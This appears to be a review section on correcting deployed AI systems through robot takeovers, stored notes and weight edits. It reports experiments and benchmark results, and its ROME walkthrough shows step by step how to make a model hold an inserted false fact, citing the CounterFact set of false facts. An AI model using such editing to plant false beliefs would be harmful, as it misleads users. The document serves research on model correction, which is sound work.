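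Fatigue is harder to assess. *RoboPrompt* (2026) argues that robots can work under supervision at scale only if correcting them takes little physical and mental effort, but there seems to be little direct evidence of how much corrections worsen as supervisors tire. The problem probably grows as robots improve. If a robot fails once in 200 attempts and each attempt takes three minutes, a supervisor has to watch for about ten hours to make one correction. Few people would stay alert enough to react quickly to that failure. Kelly and colleagues collected less data in their last round because the car rarely needed help. Robots that request help could greatly reduce the time people spend watching, but they would have to detect their own mistakes.

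### A thermos after cups

Whether a correction works on a new object depends partly on how new the object is. In *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI*, Singh, Pancholi and colleagues (2026) separate three cases. A robot may make a familiar mistake, such as reaching a little too far for an object it knows. It may meet an unseen member of a known family, such as a thermos when it has learned to grasp cups, or gravel when it has learned to walk on concrete. Or it may have no relevant skill for what it meets. They exclude this third case from the scope of their own robot, which stores new successes without changing its weights.

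Physical Intelligence reports that its corrected model folded 50 unfamiliar laundry items in a new home, working for over two hours without interruption. Most of these items were new examples of familiar kinds, since the model had practised on 11 kinds of laundry. The demonstration is impressive, but the company gives no success rate and no comparison with the model before its practice. The general model had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots. That earlier training may explain much of its success with new clothes.

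*ReCoVLA* (2026) tested a robot policy on new objects, with and without added training in recovering from failures. The objects were close variants of the originals, with a tomato replacing a pumpkin, a roll of tape replacing a cable, and a taller can replacing a shorter one. The original policy succeeded in 10.0% of trials with the new objects, while the version with recovery training succeeded in 53.3%. Another AI model helped write the rewards used in that training, so the result doesn't show that learning from human takeovers would carry over equally well.

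In *RoHIL*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested how changes in lighting affect robots trained with HIL-SERL, a method that combines human takeovers with reinforcement learning. HIL-SERL often reaches nearly perfect success at the workbench where the robot trained. The researchers changed the lamps and window light, as might happen if someone moved the robot a few metres. The table shows success rates, each from 60 trials, at 60% of their largest change in lighting.

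| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | RoHIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory module | 13% | 43% | 100% |
| Inserting a USB plug | 37% | 50% | 100% |
| Wiping a table | 17% | 33% | 87% |
| Circuit-breaker task | 23% | 13% | 83% |

The change undid most of what hours of human correction had achieved, even though the objects, movements and goal were the same as before. A person would hardly consider this a new situation, but the robot's policy works from camera images, and how much two situations overlap depends on the features the policy uses, as it did for the toy car.

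RoHIL fixed this without more corrections from the supervisors. The researchers used software to redraw the recorded videos under four other kinds of lighting, kept the recorded actions and rewards, and trained the policy further. They could produce the right variants because they knew in advance that lighting was the problem. A robot that failed because of a worn gripper or a slippery floor would need different data.

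The extra training could also damage the original skill. On the USB task, when the researchers trained on the altered videos without replaying the robot's original attempts or keeping the policy close to its earlier version, the robot succeeded in only 33% of trials under the old lighting and 57% under the new. With both safeguards, it succeeded in all 30 trials under each, although a robot with a true failure rate of nearly 10% could occasionally do that too. The researchers also varied the mix of original and new lighting in part of the training data, and results were best when three-quarters of the examples in that part showed the original lighting.

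## Single corrections: agents that keep notes and models with edited facts

Robots improve over hundreds of attempts and takeovers, but most people who correct a machine do it once. A bank employee who tells an AI assistant that it offered a customer the wrong credit card expects it to offer the right one to the next similar customer. Developers can store the correction as a note for the system to look up later, leaving the weights unchanged, or they can edit the weights just enough to alter one fact.

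### A bank assistant that writes its own rules

Tablan and colleagues, whose company makes the memory software they tested, gave an agent 97 tasks from a banking benchmark. In each task, another model plays a customer with a request. The agent must find the bank's rules among about 700 policy documents and make the right changes in a database. A program then compares the database with the correct result.

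The researchers compared an agent without a memory with two that kept notes. One of the two learned only whether each attempt had succeeded, while the other also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. Each agent attempted all 97 tasks four times, finishing one round before starting the next.

After each attempt, the agents with a memory wrote a rule in the form "WHEN the customer wants this and behaves like that, THEN take this action". An agent that had failed and didn't know the right action could record only what to avoid. If it had been given the right actions, software rejected any rule that left out an essential product name or amount. The agents could not save notes during a conversation, because they might have stored a mistake they were confident about. In later attempts, they had to search for the relevant rules themselves.

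| Model | Feedback behind the notes | Solved in round 1 | Solved in round 4 | Success over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | No notes | 6 of 97 | 7 of 97 | 6.4% |
| Mistral Large | Success or failure only | 5 of 97 | 14 of 97 | 10.3% |
| Mistral Large | Right actions after a failure | 9 of 97 | 23 of 97 | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No notes | 22 of 97 | 24 of 97 | 24.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Right actions after a failure | 26 of 97 | 48 of 97 | 39.7% |

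The notes clearly helped, more so when the agent had received the right actions than when it knew only that it had failed. In 88 cases, Mistral Large failed a task in the first round and then received the right actions. After this single correction, it solved the task in the second round in 12 of those cases, compared with 2 of 91 without a memory. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 16 of 71 cases with the correction and 9 of 75 without a memory.

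A single correction therefore made success more likely, but an agent that had received the complete solution still usually failed on its next attempt. The tasks are hard, and the best models solve only about 40% of them even with the essential policy documents already in the prompt. The simulated customer also behaves a little differently each time, so the agent has to recognise the situation in a new conversation.

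The notes had no visible effect on other tasks. Late in the first round, the agents could look up lessons from most of the earlier tasks, yet they did about as well in that round as agents without a memory. Tablan and colleagues suspect this is because each task in the benchmark depends on its own rule. That is plausible, but it means we can't learn from the study whether a note helps with a new kind of request.

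Agents with notes also sometimes failed tasks they had solved in the previous round. When Mistral Large had notes based on the right actions and solved a task, it solved the same task in the next round 65% of the time. Without a memory, it still repeated a success 61% of the time, because some tasks are easier than others. Notes made more difference to Claude Sonnet 5, which repeated its successes 83% of the time with them and 70% without.

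### How soon a stored correction works, and how far it reaches

A company that retrains its system once a week takes an average of three and a half days to fix a mistake that a user reports at a random time. If 20 people a day ask the question that the system gets wrong, it will give about 70 more wrong answers before the fix. Bang and colleagues count this delay as correction lag, and they measure it separately from "post-feedback performance", which is accuracy after the update on questions that need the same correction. A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

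Their own system has almost no lag because it only has to save the correction. Each saved item contains a question, the right answer and a passage of evidence. When a new question q arrives, the system gives every item a score,

λ · sim(q, stored question) + (1 − λ) · sim(q, stored evidence),

and puts the items with the highest scores into the model's prompt. Here sim measures how close two texts are in meaning, and the researchers set λ to 0.5 so that both parts count equally.

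This similarity determines how far a correction spreads, as the overlap between features did for the toy car. When the researchers used a search that matches words instead of meanings, stored corrections raised accuracy by only 1.0 percentage point, compared with 13.6 on the same questions when the search matched meanings. Searching by meaning can also retrieve irrelevant answers. For "What do you practice in a dojo?", the system retrieved saved answers about when karate became legal again in the Soviet Union and which organisations hold tournaments.

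The test was also favourable. Bang and colleagues produced the corrections by rewording the test questions, so every question had a close match in the store. Real users' questions will often resemble the stored corrections less closely.

Grassi measured how many corrections a system needs when people ask for the same thing in many ways. In the experiment with bank messages, Grassi's system, which stores corrected messages, needed 38 corrections (nearly four per category) to reach 10% accuracy on the ten new categories and about 100 (about ten per category) to reach 70%. One stored message therefore covers only a small part of what customers might write.

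Stored corrections did better than training when feedback was rare. When users corrected only one wrong answer in ten, Grassi's system still reached 65.5% on the new categories and stayed at 95.6% on the old ones. Among the methods that update weights, only the online learner that had forgotten all the old categories learned anything about the new ones.

A small store can also lose older information. When Grassi's system kept only the 100 most recent messages, it was 98.8% accurate on the new categories and 1.4% on the old ones, because new messages had replaced the old ones. With room for 5,000 messages and random deletion, it did almost as well as with unlimited storage.

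### Wrong, vague and missing feedback

People who correct a system sometimes make mistakes. Bang and colleagues corrupted the system's stored corrections in several ways and retested it on the same questions. The table shows its accuracy.

| Stored corrections | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None from the expert yet | 36.2% |
| All correct | 49.2% |
| A quarter wrong | 48.7% |
| Half wrong | 44.1% |
| Three-quarters wrong | 37.2% |
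| A right and a wrong answer for each question | 43.9% |
| Long, vague explanations | 34.7% |
| No answer given | 33.2% |

The system tolerated a fair number of wrong corrections, but it did slightly worse with vague or blank corrections than with none. The same happened on one of the two other sets of questions.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, tested how bad feedback affects a training method that changes a model's weights. A small assistant model works through a series of research or office tasks, and a simulated user gives it one score and one comment on each. The model then attempts the task seven more times in a copy of the original files. A frozen copy of the model turns the user's feedback into a marking scheme and grades these attempts, and training favours those with higher grades.

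The assistant was trained on 320 research tasks under different feedback conditions, then tested on 200 new ones. It scored 21.3 out of 100 before training, 29.0 after training with misleading comments on 80% of the tasks, and 29.1 after training with scores but no comments. It also improved when half the feedback was missing during training.

The assistant reached 28.2 even when the marking scheme ignored the user's feedback and relied only on the task description, so most of the improvement came from practice and the poor feedback added almost nothing. The misleading comments also came with correct scores, which made the test easier. Both points weaken Tan and colleagues' conclusion that their method is robust to imperfect feedback. Good feedback helped more. With it, the assistant scored 32.6 after 300 tasks, and after all 1,800 tasks feedback had raised its score from 37.4 to 41.2.

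### The case for leaving the weights alone

The main argument for keeping weights frozen is that an update to shared weights can change what a system does anywhere, whereas a note only affects conversations where the system retrieves it. The results mostly support this. Of the 13 tasks that Mistral Large solved at least once without a memory, it still solved 10 with notes on the right actions, a loss small enough to be chance.

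Notes are also easier to inspect. An employee can read a rule, find out which conversation it came from and delete it if it is wrong, which nobody can do with a change spread over millions of weights. Grassi's system also gives each entry a digital fingerprint that depends on the entry before it, so an auditor can detect any later change to the record. But this makes entries harder to remove, since deleting one breaks the chain of fingerprints.

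A company can keep its notes when it replaces the model, whereas fine-tuned weights would be of no direct use to a different model. Tablan and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each other's finished notes. Claude's success rate rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with rules written by Mistral Large, the weaker model. Mistral Large reached 28.9% with Claude's rules, compared with 24% by the fourth round with its own.

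Freezing an agent's weights only partly helps with certification, because the agent's behaviour also depends on its notes. An agent tested with an empty memory may behave differently once it has 500 rules, some of which may conflict, so an auditor would have to repeat the tests as rules accumulate.

Software that manages notes can also lose them. Tablan and colleagues cite research by Zahn and Chana in which software that condensed a model's working memory lost 60% of the facts in it. The software also dropped some limits on the model's behaviour without warning. A company that relies on a note to prevent a serious mistake needs to check that the note is still there.

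### A note must be found, read and followed

Tan and colleagues examined why notes often fail. In one case, an agent had to check the arithmetic in a research paper. Its search matched the subject but not the kind of work, so it retrieved a successful earlier job that had compared the same paper's method with its code. That job gave no help with the arithmetic, and the agent skipped most of the required checks.

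They also let agents write reusable instructions, called skills, and decide when to read them. The table compares a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, with a stronger one, GLM-5.2, on research tasks.

| Model doing the work | Model writing the skills | How often it read them | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | No skills | – | 56.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.04% | 57.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | GLM-5.2 | 0.51% | 56.8 |
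| GLM-5.2 | No skills | – | 81.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | Qwen3.5-9B | 34.7% | 87.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 80.0% | 87.5 |

Better instructions did not help the small model, Qwen, because it hardly ever opened them. Reading them would not have been enough either. When both models worked with the same skill, GLM-5.2 averaged 91.4 and Qwen 63.0 on the 83 tasks that both completed. In one of these tasks, GLM-5.2 met all 11 of the user's criteria and Qwen met two.

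For a small model, training may therefore be the better way to use feedback. Tan and colleagues tested both approaches on Gemma4-E4B, another small model, using new research tasks after the full series. The model scored 24.9 with a store of successful cases and 26.9 with written skills, compared with 37.0 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 41.2 after their own method. On an outside research benchmark, the skills lowered its score from 35.4 to 30.9. The gap between stored cases and their own method was much smaller for office work, where the model scored 45.6 and 46.8 respectively.

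Designers can also make retrieval automatic, so that the model doesn't have to look for a note. In *Dejavu*, Wu, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained a separate network to do this for robots. At every step, it retrieves a similar past episode and uses it to adjust the movement chosen by a frozen policy.

### Changing one fact in the weights

Model editing tries to make a correction part of the model itself, so that nobody has to find or read anything. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, which many later methods built on. To make GPT-2 XL treat the physicist Pierre Curie as a medical scientist, ROME works as follows:

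1. Find the layer that matters most for recalling the fact. Researchers disturb the name "Pierre Curie" in the input, then restore the network's normal activity one place at a time to see where this brings back the original answer.
2. Treat that layer's weights W as a lookup table. The name produces a list of numbers k\*, the key, and the layer turns it into another list, Wk\*, which carries what the model associates with Curie.
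3. Search for a new list v\* that makes the model complete "Pierre Curie's area of work is" with "medicine".
4. Change W so that the key k\* now produces v\*, while altering the results for other keys as little as possible.

The effect of the last step on any other key k is

new result = Wk + (v\* − Wk\*) · (u·k) / (u·k\*).

Here u is a version of k\* adjusted for how often its features occur in ordinary text. For Curie's own key, the fraction at the end equals 1, so the full change applies. If another scientist's key gives a fraction of 0.05, that key receives 5% of the change. The toy car's update had the same form.

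The researchers tested whether the edit survived rewording and whether it changed the model's descriptions of similar people. After the edit, the model described Curie as a physician in various phrasings and didn't change its description of another physicist, Robert Millikan. Several competing methods made the model describe Millikan as a biologist or a medical scientist. ROME's developers also built CounterFact, which, according to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), contains 21,919 false facts to insert, with reworded prompts and prompts about neighbouring subjects.

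### Prince's new sibling

A change to one fact usually requires changes to others. If Lionel Messi joins a club in another country, he probably plays in a different league and lives somewhere else. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) called these consequences ripple effects and introduced a test for them, RippleEdits. One example in the test is an edit that gives the musician Prince a sibling called Nicholas Carminowe.

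The table lists questions that follow from this edit, with the accuracy for each kind of question. The figures come from edits to facts about well-known subjects in GPT-2 XL, made with MEMIT, an extension of ROME for changing many facts at once.

| Question after the edit | What should happen | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince is now an answer | 6.7% |
| What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Carminowe's profession is now included | 45.2% |
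| Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe is now included, since Prince founded it | 21.2% |
| Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe is now included, since this is Prince's full name | 100% |
| Who is Prince's sibling, other than Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson is still an answer | 100% |
| Who is Prince's mother? | The answer stays the same | 24.3% |

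The edited models did well when the question was nearly the same as the edit and badly when they had to draw a conclusion from it. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and only questions whose original answers the model had known. In the last row, the model usually got other facts about the same person wrong after an edit, even though it had known them before. ROME did not change the model's answer about Robert Millikan in the earlier test, but that test covered neighbouring people, so it could not detect damage to what the model knew about the edited person.

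The reverse question probably fails because it produces a different key. The edit changes what the layer produces for the key that comes from Prince's name, so it has little effect on a question about Nicholas Carminowe, even though the two facts are logically the same. In another model, GPT-J, ROME got 53.8% of such logical consequences right for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for famous ones, which are connected to many more facts.

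Later work has found the same weakness. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that edited models do worse as questions require more steps of reasoning. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes logical consequences like the reverse question as the hardest kind. RippleEdits scores cover only edits that worked, so a method could score well by failing at every difficult edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does not draw strong conclusions from differences in these scores because the methods it compared succeeded on different sets of edits.

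### From 96% in the laboratory to 38.5% in use

Edited models answer even the original question less reliably than early tests suggested. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, collected ordinary questions that a model had answered wrongly, edited in the right answers one at a time, and asked the questions again. Six editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average with Llama-2-7b-chat, whereas earlier research had reported about 96%.

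Most of the gap came from how researchers had scored the answers. Earlier tests used teacher forcing, in which the model sees the correct earlier tokens of the answer as it predicts each new one. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the model's own earlier output therefore has no influence on the rest. Suppose an answer has three tokens and the model gets each one right 80% of the time when the earlier ones are right. A test that counts matching tokens would give it 80%, but a user would see a fully correct answer only 0.8³ = 51% of the time.

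The old tests also cut off the model's reply at the length of the correct answer. In one experiment with ROME on Llama-3-8B, success fell from 95.4% to 47.8% when the reply continued until the model ended it. Many edited models gave the right answer and then added errors. For a question about April Fools' Day whose correct answer was "April 1st", one model wrote that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

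A deployed model would need many edits, one after another. Yang and colleagues tested three models, and after 1,000 edits ROME's success rate was 0.1% on each. A simple form of fine-tuning did best, at 40.5%, and the other methods averaged about 3%. The models averaged only 21% on a measure of how well they preserved unrelated knowledge. When the researchers made 100 edits in five batches of 20, each new batch damaged the earlier edits, and the later batches worked less well even when first applied.

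*Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) attributes such damage to noise that every edit adds to the weights along with the intended change. Its method limits the size of each change and preserves more of the model's general ability. This should make a long series of edits less harmful, but the paper tests it only on facts, one edit at a time.

### Notes and edits on the same questions

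Cohen and colleagues compared editing a model's weights with putting the new fact into the prompt after the words "Imagine that", and asked the same questions each way. For well-known subjects, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model got 57.2% of the logical consequences right with the fact in the prompt, compared with 22.0% after an edit with ROME. It kept 78.0% of the other facts about the subject with the prompt, compared with 20.6% after the edit.

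Text in a prompt is available at every step of the model's reasoning, which may be why it works better for distant consequences. The two methods also failed differently. When LLaMA failed with the fact in its prompt, it declined to answer 71% of the time, which usually does less harm than inventing an answer. After a ROME edit, it declined in 45% of failures and gave a new wrong answer or unrelated text in 34.5%.

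However, the researchers put the right fact in the prompt. A deployed system would have to find it first, and a question about the founder of Paisley Park Records may not look similar enough to a note about Prince's siblings. An edit needs no search, and rewording the question lowers its success rate relatively little. In the realistic tests by Yang and colleagues, ROME's edits to Llama-3-8B succeeded on 69.1% of the original questions and 57.0% of the reworded ones. Edits therefore work best on near variants of the original question, provided that the model has only a few edits.

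Notes hold up much better than edits in large numbers. Bang and colleagues filled their store with about 150,000 items before adding the expert's corrections. Grassi reports 99% accuracy in a store of ten million entries, although the search found far fewer of the closest matches than with ten thousand. If one note is wrong, a developer can delete it without touching the others. Undoing one edit among hundreds is much harder because later edits have changed the same weights. The safest method is to restore a saved copy of the model and redo all the other edits.

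ROME also needs a fact with a subject, such as Pierre Curie or Prince. It could correct a chatbot that gives the wrong closing time for a shop. But flattering users and driving past school buses are habits that can occur with any user or at any bus stop, so ROME would have no single key to change. A developer can at least describe such a habit in a note.
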